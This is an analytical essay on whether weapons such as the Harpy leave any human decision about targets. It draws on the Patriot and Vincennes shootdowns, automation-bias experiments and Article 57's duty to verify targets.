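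The courts have not settled the technical question either. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the matter depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In a separate case that summer, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

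Amodei's claim concerned large general-purpose models such as Claude, so it is not evidence about the Harpy or about a drone with a small recognition program. But people object to those weapons both for their unreliability and for the lack of human judgment, and a critic's response to better test results shows which concern they have. Asaro's objection would still apply to a seeker that never made a false match, because no person would have considered the life it was about to take. Someone who objects only to unreliability should be able to say what error rate they would accept, and in what surroundings, but Amodei does not give a rate.

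Better testing could answer part of the reliability objection, for instance by showing that a seeker mistakes only 0.2% of lorries for launchers in many kinds of terrain. An operator who cannot confirm the target also needs recent information about the area, because testing cannot show whether the launchers are still in the valley this afternoon. An army could answer this part of the objection only by refusing to launch without that information.

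## What a human check before impact adds

An operator who still has a link to a drone can look through its camera before it strikes and see whether the launchers are in the valley. A check like this can do three things:

- It can supply a second source of evidence about what the object is.
- It can take account of things outside the target profile, such as a driver who gets out with his hands up, or a school bus that pulls in beside the lorry.
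- It can stop the attack.

The benefits of a human check depend on different conditions. A second source of evidence has to be independent of the first, noticing a bus takes time and a wide enough picture, and stopping the attack takes a working link. An operator may have one without the others. A reconnaissance crew might phone to say that the lorry belongs to a farmer after jamming has cut the link to the drone. Or the link might work while the screen shows only a box labelled "military truck", so the operator can stop the attack but has no reason to.

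### How much a second look improves the odds

In the earlier example of an area with five launchers and 200 lorries, only 54% of the seeker's matches were right. Suppose an operator now looks at every match and approves 95% of the real launchers. The benefit depends on how many of the wrongly matched lorries the operator recognises:

| The operator's check | Launchers approved, on average | Lorries approved, on average | Approved attacks that are right |
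|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.75 | 4 | about 54% |
| Rejects one wrong match in ten | 4.5 | 3.6 | about 56% |
| Rejects nine wrong matches in ten | 4.5 | 0.4 | about 92% |

An operator with a live picture from a second drone at a different angle might get nine in ten right. One who sees only the seeker's image will probably do worse, because a long load under a tarpaulin may look like a launcher to a person as well as to the software. Even the same image helps a little, because people and software make somewhat different mistakes, but a label without an image doesn't help.

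The second source could be software. According to the Bloomberg story on NDTV, several targeting experts hope that software could compare planned targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for someone to review. A drone without a link could carry a similar map and be programmed not to attack anything beside a marked school. This would protect a clinic that is on the map, but not a bus, because the map would not show where the bus is.

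### Approving an attack and stopping one

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, an operator can notice a bus and press a button, but cannot find out who is on board.

The effect of a human check also depends on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If a drone loses its link to the operator, requiring approval prevents the attack, while allowing only a veto lets it go ahead.

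### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

We can use official inquiries into mistaken shootdowns to test the common assumption that if somebody approved an attack, somebody decided on its target. The crews in these cases checked radar displays before launch, rather than confirming what a seeker had found. But like an operator confirming a seeker's target, they had to judge within minutes or less whether an identification was right.

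On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the battery's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and fired when they got no answer.

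The query added almost nothing as an independent check. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind of query, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq could answer. Patriot's software also treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply had already helped produce the symbol that the Patriot crew were trying to check.

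The British inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have saved it. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

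The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, officers wanted a "second look" before it fired. According to Hawley, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor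 neared the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down, killing the pilot.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command reached a different conclusion, that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement is weak evidence if they all relied on the same false track. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. If he is right, the interceptor's seeker found an object that nobody had selected, even by mistake.

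The two cases differ in what people decided. The people who shot down the Tornado chose to destroy that particular object, although they were wrong about what it was. In the other case, the tactical director gave an order that caused a launch, but he had not decided to fire at anything. An Army board thought the available evidence would have justified stopping the interceptor in flight, and it recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight.

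Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing afterwards recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units". The Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This gave someone with a wider view a real chance to refuse. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

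### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with some 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

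The mistake began with a single radio reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used. It may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed his query at the airport and the equipment didn't follow the airliner automatically. He reported the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

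Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive data that don't fit. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on. A glance at the console in front of him would have shown they were wrong, but he said he had no reason to doubt the people making them.

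Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide whether to fire. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he weighed the evidence and held off because the ship had detected none of the emissions he would have expected from a fighter. The two officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the importance of the false reports that the airliner was descending. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

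The American military was investigating itself, and Crowe put the principal blame on Iran. The investigation's findings about the altitude are easier to believe because they reflect badly on an American crew. They also show that having independent evidence isn't enough. The correct altitude was on the consoles, but the captain was watching large screens that couldn't show altitude in real time, and the people he relied on didn't check the consoles.

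Better radar has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 another American cruiser shot down an F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. The crew's stress during a Houthi attack was one of several factors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Few experiments have studied it with military participants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their findings in *What is Human in Judgment?* as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

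In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each aircraft they were shown in a picture was their own side's or the enemy's. They went by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After they answered, most received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task.

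In the easier rounds, where participants could see all they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which were 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public. The adjustment matters because the public's score was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer.

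The opposite error, rejecting good advice, is called algorithm aversion, and it could make an operator's check result in many missed targets. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of the easier rounds in both groups, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice across all cadets. The paper's percentage is out of 516, which is close to that total.

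The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when they heard it was still being tested (4.6%). Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but it could not make the cadets more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right.

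The results suggest that trained people with evidence of their own can resist a machine's mistakes fairly well. They are weaker evidence about an operator approving strikes. The participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a drone's operator may see the software's label at the same time as the vehicle. Armies could copy the order used in the experiment by hiding the label until the operator has judged the picture. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the error that matters most for a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it. The cadets were also not under fire and took the survey for a small amount of course credit.

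Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry doesn't support that account. It found that Aegis had collected accurate data, but Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and the crew themselves had entered the aircraft as an F-14. The crew therefore overlooked accurate data but did not overrule a correct identification.

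A better seeker may also weaken the operator's check. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 300 correct matches in a row will probably not check the next one closely.

### Does a nominal check count as a decision?

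An operator's approval is nominal if they know nothing beyond the machine's output or have no time to use what they know. Hawley writes that developers and users claim to have "positive human control" even when this means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but that could be true even when the crew is badly trained.

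It is hard to establish how common nominal approval is. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended suspected combatants as targets, said people had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. Even if they are right, a person can spend longer on a recommendation without learning anything new about it.

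Suppose there are two attacks, and a human confirms the target only in the second. In the first, an operator spends half an hour studying a range of hills and establishes that they contain three enemy radars and no civilians. She doesn't mind which radar she destroys, and she launches a Harpy that nobody can call back. In the second, an operator sits at a screen where labelled boxes appear over blurred vehicles. He has four seconds for each and has approved every one so far.

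The comparison is awkward for both sides of the argument. If his click counts as a human decision, it seems odd to deny that her launch does, since she knew more and thought for longer. If neither counts, then many attacks that armies now carry out lack a human decision, including some with a person officially in the loop.

Someone who thinks the Harpy chooses the target can say that the man at the screen approved an attack on a particular vehicle, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, while the woman who launched the Harpy never settled on a particular radar. This view is consistent, but it counts his click as a decision because he approved a specific target, which has little to do with how careful or informed he was. Anyone who wants humans to make these decisions because they exercise judgement should prefer her launch to his click.

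Critics can instead accept that neither counts as a human decision. Asaro comes close to this when he compares a poorly trained person confirming listed targets to an automaton. Much present practice would then fail his standard, and a ban on only those weapons without a link would not cover much of it.

Supporters of a human check can also argue that even a poor one might prevent a strike on a school bus. That depends on how often operators refuse, which armies could test by inserting false matches into exercises, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. The false matches are necessary because an operator who has approved 300 genuine targets in a row has not shown that he would reject a false one.

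Those who see the sensor as a tool can welcome the comparison, since it suggests that a careful launch is enough. Jan Maarten Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that under the American directive a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can override it, so the power to intervene doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous. He adds that choosing targets may occupy hundreds of people for months. On this view, most of the judgement takes place before the last few seconds. Davidovic likewise observes that under the main international proposals, humans would exercise judgement before or when an army deploys a weapon.

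But defenders then have to hold launches to the same standard. A strike on a headquarters may follow months of work by hundreds of people, which is not true of a drone that a crew sends towards a road because of one radio message. Judgement at launch may also be formally present but, in Davidovic's phrase, "substantively ineffectual" if software has proposed the area and the type of target and the operator merely presses the button.

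Even someone who studied the hills before launch can't account for a family that parks beside one of the radars an hour after it. A person with a clear picture and a working link could take the family into account, but someone with four seconds and a blurred screen probably would not notice them.

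## Whether the legal duty to verify a target can be met before launch

The laws of war oblige attackers to check what they are about to strike. An operator without a link to the munition can do so only before launch, and that check would miss a family that parks beside the target radar afterwards. Lawyers disagree about whether such a check can be enough.

### What Article 57 requires

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything with special protection. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An air-defence radar normally qualifies by its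 nature. A hotel may qualify by its use while soldiers sleep there, but not after they leave.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. An early draft required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified targets correctly. British delegates called this unrealistic, and negotiators settled on a duty to make an effort. An operator who did everything feasible and still hit a farmer's lorry has therefore not necessarily broken this rule.

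The duty to verify a target can apply to junior personnel. Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior officers could realistically carry it out, but according to Sari most states now reject that limit. The British military manual extends the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. This would cover a drone operator who chooses where to send the drone.

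Two other rules matter when nobody can see the target:

- *Doubt*: if it is unclear whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. A similar presumption protects people.
- *Cancellation*: an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

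Some of the countries that make these weapons, including the United States (HARM), Israel (Harpy) and Turkey (Kargu-2), are not parties to the Protocol. India and Pakistan have not joined either, but Russia and Ukraine have. The Protocol had 169 parties in April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as binding. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty to verify targets among these rules. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that Article 57 wrote down an existing duty, although the ICRC's commentary had called it new. The ICRC also says that the customary rules on attacks apply in civil wars. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible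 precautions to verify targets, and the U.S. Department of Defense added a section on it to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023. An army's duty to verify its targets therefore depends little on whether its state has joined the Protocol, though states disagree about how sure the army has to be.

### When the attack begins

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with a treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

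On this reading, the operator of a Harpy must be satisfied before launch that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the flight. The operator must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on target types, area and duration.

The ICRC also says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, which is compatible with its view that nobody chooses the particular target.

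Sari thinks activation is the wrong moment to complete verification. He argues that the duty concerns the actual object struck, not its category. An operator who knows that rocket launchers are military may still not know whether the object on the road is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty's wording supports him, since it refers to "the objectives to be attacked". A 2005 judgment on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town also supports him, because the international tribunal looked for credible intelligence about that target and found none.

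If nobody knows which radar a Harpy will find, nobody can finish verifying the target before launch. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues until the seeker has selected a radar. He adds that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it allows only people to make legal assessments and one of those assessments cannot be made before launch. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept roughly that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

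The ICRC has a possible answer. Let M(x) mean "x could trigger a strike during the flight" and L(x) mean "x will be a lawful target if struck". The operator needs to establish:

∀x (M(x) → L(x))

If everything in the area that the sensor could match is a lawful target, then so is whichever radar the munition hits, and the operator does not need to check that radar individually. An operator might know this about an evacuated valley where the only possible matches are enemy radars. They could hardly know it about a busy road, because they cannot list everything that might match or predict what will drive along it later.

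Sari is probably right that the operator in the valley has not verified a particular radar, but the operator's general knowledge of the area may still be enough to prevent an attack on a civilian object. The disagreement is partly about when an attack begins, which lawyers have not settled. If it begins at launch, a sound assessment of the whole valley can be completed before the attack. If it begins when the seeker selects a radar, some verification remains to be done after launch, and there may be no person who can do it.

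### Dividing verification between people and a seeker

Sari breaks verification into four elements:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target meets the definition of a military objective;
4. singling out the target, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the earlier steps apply.

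Under NATO's targeting procedure, staff may complete the first three steps for a bridge weeks before the strike. The crew completes the last step by confirming that the bridge in front of them is the one in the file. Sari says verification is complete only then, because the earlier steps all concerned a description of the bridge.

He then considers how people and seekers might share the four elements in two types of weapon. The first is based on the Harpy and the second on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software can recognise targets in camera images. He imagines sending the second weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are.

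| Element | Weapon based on the Harpy | Weapon based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area and store the radar signals; the seeker listens for emissions | People choose the area and define the target types; the seeker searches camera images |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the seeker compares the signals | People set how close a match must be; the seeker compares learned visual features |
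| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that these radars are military objectives | People decide before launch that both types are military objectives |
| Singling out the target | The seeker settles on one emitter and attacks it | The seeker ranks the objects it finds, chooses among them and tracks its choice until impact |

Sari thinks the Harpy does a modest share of the verification. A hostile radar signal defines the target category, so recognising the signal applies the operator's legal judgement quite directly. The munition attacks once it confirms a match, so it need not track a target for long. Its manufacturer says it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

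The second weapon's software looks for visual features that military vehicles usually have, but civilian vehicles may have them too. After choosing a vehicle, the weapon has to keep tracking it. If it could also adjust its own target profiles, it might change the legal category that people had approved. This configuration is hypothetical. In the SPICE-250's standard use, the operator assigns a particular target to each weapon before release. Its maker, Rafael, has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target.

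Sari overstates how fully a target can be legally characterised before launch. Whether an object is a military objective depends on the military advantage of attacking it at the time, and he cites the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven's view that commanders therefore cannot rely on abstract categories alone. This seldom matters for an enemy air-defence radar, because destroying one nearly always helps the attacker. It matters much more for a lorry that soldiers have borrowed from a farmer and may return that afternoon.

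This is one reason the ICRC (2026) asked the GGE in August to restore a provision from earlier drafts that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The limit would allow many uses of the Harpy, but would probably rule out sending a drone to look for civilian lorries that an army has requisitioned, even if the drone recognised them perfectly.

### A valley surveyed an hour earlier

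At ten in the morning, a reconnaissance drone films two enemy air-defence radars of the same type in a valley, one beside a quarry and the other 100 metres from an empty farmhouse. At eleven, an operator launches a Harpy with no communications link and restricts it to the valley for two hours. At half past twelve, one of the radars starts transmitting and the munition dives onto it.

| What matters at impact | What the operator knew at launch | What the seeker could detect | What could have changed |
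|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the object is an enemy radar | Two were there an hour earlier | Whether the signal matches | The enemy could have brought in a decoy transmitter |
| Whether destroying it would bring a military advantage | Both belonged to a working air-defence network | Whether it was transmitting | The enemy could have left the valley and abandoned the radar |
| Whether the attack would endanger civilians | The farmhouse was empty | Nothing | A family could have come home |

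The seeker gives some protection against striking an abandoned radar, because such a radar is unlikely to transmit. It does not protect the family if they have returned to the farmhouse, and by half past twelve the picture of the farmhouse is two and a half hours old.

Quéguiner says that attackers must update their information if time passes between planning an attack and carrying it out. If the attack begins at launch, the operator should try to get a newer picture at eleven. If it begins when the seeker selects the radar, the duty to update continues until half past twelve. A second reconnaissance drone might then show the family arriving, but the operator could not recall the Harpy.

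Under the ICRC's reading, the operator must decide before launch whether somebody might return to the farmhouse. If a washing line in the pictures suggests that people still live there, their return is reasonably foreseeable. The operator could leave that end of the valley out of the search area or shorten the search to 20 minutes. If a strike on the second radar would still risk excessive civilian harm after these steps, the operator must not launch the munition.

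Under Sari's reading, people have already characterised the radars as military, and the seeker can finish verifying the one it finds. The duty to verify then seems easier to meet, provided the seeker is reliable. But Sari also argues that the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks with excessive civilian harm, starts to apply only once a person or the weapon has chosen a particular radar. At that point, nobody can consider the farmhouse, and the Harpy's seeker cannot detect it.

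Sari offers three ways to deal with this problem. The weapon could send information back to a person, which requires a communications link. Its software could carry out the proportionality assessment, which is beyond current systems according to most of the lawyers he cites. Or the weapon could abandon the attack whenever it detected a possible danger to civilians, which requires a sensor that can pick up houses and people. A munition that senses only radar signals can do none of these things, so his reading may be harder for this attack to satisfy than the ICRC's, although he is more willing to let machines perform legal tasks.

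Article 57 requires people to refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. This wording partly supports the operator, because it suggests an assessment before launch, based on what the attacker expects. With two known radars, an operator can estimate the danger around each and assess whether either strike would be excessive. Sari's objection is stronger if the valley may contain radars the survey missed, since the operator cannot estimate the danger around an unknown radar.

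### Does choosing a weapon without a link excuse the missing check?

If the law excused operators from verifying a target whenever their weapon sends nothing back, an army could escape much of the duty by buying such weapons. An operator might argue for this exception on the grounds that Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and that nobody can feasibly check a target through such a weapon.

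The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons. According to the ICRC, this may sometimes require a weapon that allows a person to intervene, and a feature such as automatic deactivation does not fulfil the duty by itself.

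Sari partly agrees. He thinks that, all else being equal, the attacker must involve people if they could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, he thinks a seeker could carry out all four elements, provided it was reliable enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

The result depends on what alternatives the operator had:

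- The operator has two drones that can reach the target, one with a working link, and nothing is jamming the area. Choosing the drone without a link because it takes five minutes less to prepare would be hard to justify.
- Jamming would cut any radio link. The operator loses little by choosing a drone without one, but may still be able to watch the road with a separate reconnaissance drone until just before launch.
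- The army owns only drones without links. The operator cannot choose a better one that day, though they can still wait, use artillery or call off the attack.

The third situation leaves a gap because a procurement decision made years earlier limits what is feasible now. Quéguiner says the law does not oblige armies to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, only to use the best means reasonably available. Sari cites the lawyer Kimberley Trapp's suggestion that states have a duty to develop information-gathering capabilities that match their resources. Such a duty would narrow the gap for a rich army that deliberately bought drones without links, but a poor army might truthfully say it could afford nothing else.

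Even after doing every feasible check, an operator may still know too little to attack lawfully. Quéguiner writes that commanders may attack only when all the available information convinces them that the target is military, and that bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. A 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, cited by Sari, similarly ruled out an attack when the attacker had no information that a military objective existed or where it was. Launching a Harpy without knowing a radar's exact position may be compatible with this if there is good evidence that enemy radars are in the valley, but it would be much harder to defend if the operator knows nothing about the valley.

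The rule on cancelling attacks raises a similar difficulty. The treaty says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if a problem becomes apparent, while the ICRC describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel it. Read literally, the treaty would seem to be violated by an artillery crew that learned of a mistake while its shell was in the air. The ICRC's version makes more sense, but it is also easier to satisfy when the weapon has no communications link, so much of the rule's protection then depends on the earlier choice of weapon.

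### How sure an attacker has to be

Article 57 gives no percentage, and governments and lawyers have described the required certainty in very different ways. Sari compares several of them:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt gives the target the benefit of the presumption |
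| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

These phrases could lead to different decisions about the same seeker. If 54% of its matches were right, as in the earlier case of five launchers among 200 lorries, an attack would satisfy the Norwegian wording taken literally, but few people would call 54% reasonable certainty.

The U.S. Department of Defense changed how its law-of-war manual treats doubt about targets in 2023. Earlier text had warned that a legal presumption of civilian status might encourage fighters to hide among civilians, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point. The manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The commentary quotes the manual as calling this presumption the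 "starting point" for a good-faith military judgement. The Department stressed that commanders may still act quickly on such judgements in intense conflicts.

NATO calls the last check before an attack "positive identification." Its doctrine requires reasonable certainty that an entity with a defined function and location is a valid military objective. This sounds somewhat stricter than the American standard, but for a Harpy, the difference in what the two standards cover matters more.

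Before launch, an operator can believe in good faith that anything the munition finds in the valley will be an enemy radar. That belief may satisfy the American rule on doubt, but the operator has not positively identified a particular radar, because they do not yet know which one the munition will strike or where it is. The seeker may do something similar when it finds a signal, which is why Sari speaks of an "analogue" of positive identification.

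The two standards partly overlap. The US manual also instructs attackers to confirm that the object they are about to attack is the intended target. For a missile fired at one known radar, this suggests the same sort of check as NATO's. For a Harpy, it is unclear what this confirmation would involve if the operator intended to hit any radar of a given type. NATO's phrase describes an operational procedure rather than a rule of international law, so failing to follow it does not automatically violate that law.

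Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the law sets no fixed threshold of certainty. Sari agrees, and says the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. An officer might accept more doubt about a radar guiding missiles at aircraft over an empty desert than about a parked lorry near a market.

A person looking at the target can allow for differences in civilian traffic between areas, but a seeker without a link to its operator follows whatever rule its developers or operator set before launch. Sari suggests that a system can respect the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That would help, but a fixed cut-off does not guarantee a fixed level of certainty, because matches with the same score are less often right where there are more civilian lorries. The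 operator would have to choose a cut-off for the area and abandon the attack if the traffic became too hard to predict.

### Lawful attacks and human decisions

An attack can be lawful even if nobody chose the particular target. If an operator sends a Harpy into empty hills with up-to-date information, a reliable target profile and tight limits on time and area, a strike on whichever radar it finds could be lawful on both the ICRC's and Sari's views. The legal conclusion depends on what the operator could establish about the hills, so it would be the same if the Harpy found a different radar there.

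People can also break the law when they choose a target themselves. During the shelling of Dubrovnik, people rather than a weapon's seeker chose to fire on the Old Town, and the tribunal found no credible intelligence to support treating it as a military target.

Quéguiner discusses a less clear-cut case from the 2003 war in Iraq. American forces reportedly attacked buildings where they thought senior Iraqi leaders were staying, without firm knowledge of who was inside. Human Rights Watch reported that they had relied on intercepted satellite phone signals to locate the leaders. A phone's owner might have given it to someone else, and the human sources meant to confirm the signals seem to have been unreliable. Quéguiner thought such strikes were hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets, though he was relying on reports and lacked the full intelligence.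 People had selected each building, but they may have known less about who was inside than the Harpy's operator knew about the radars in the hills.
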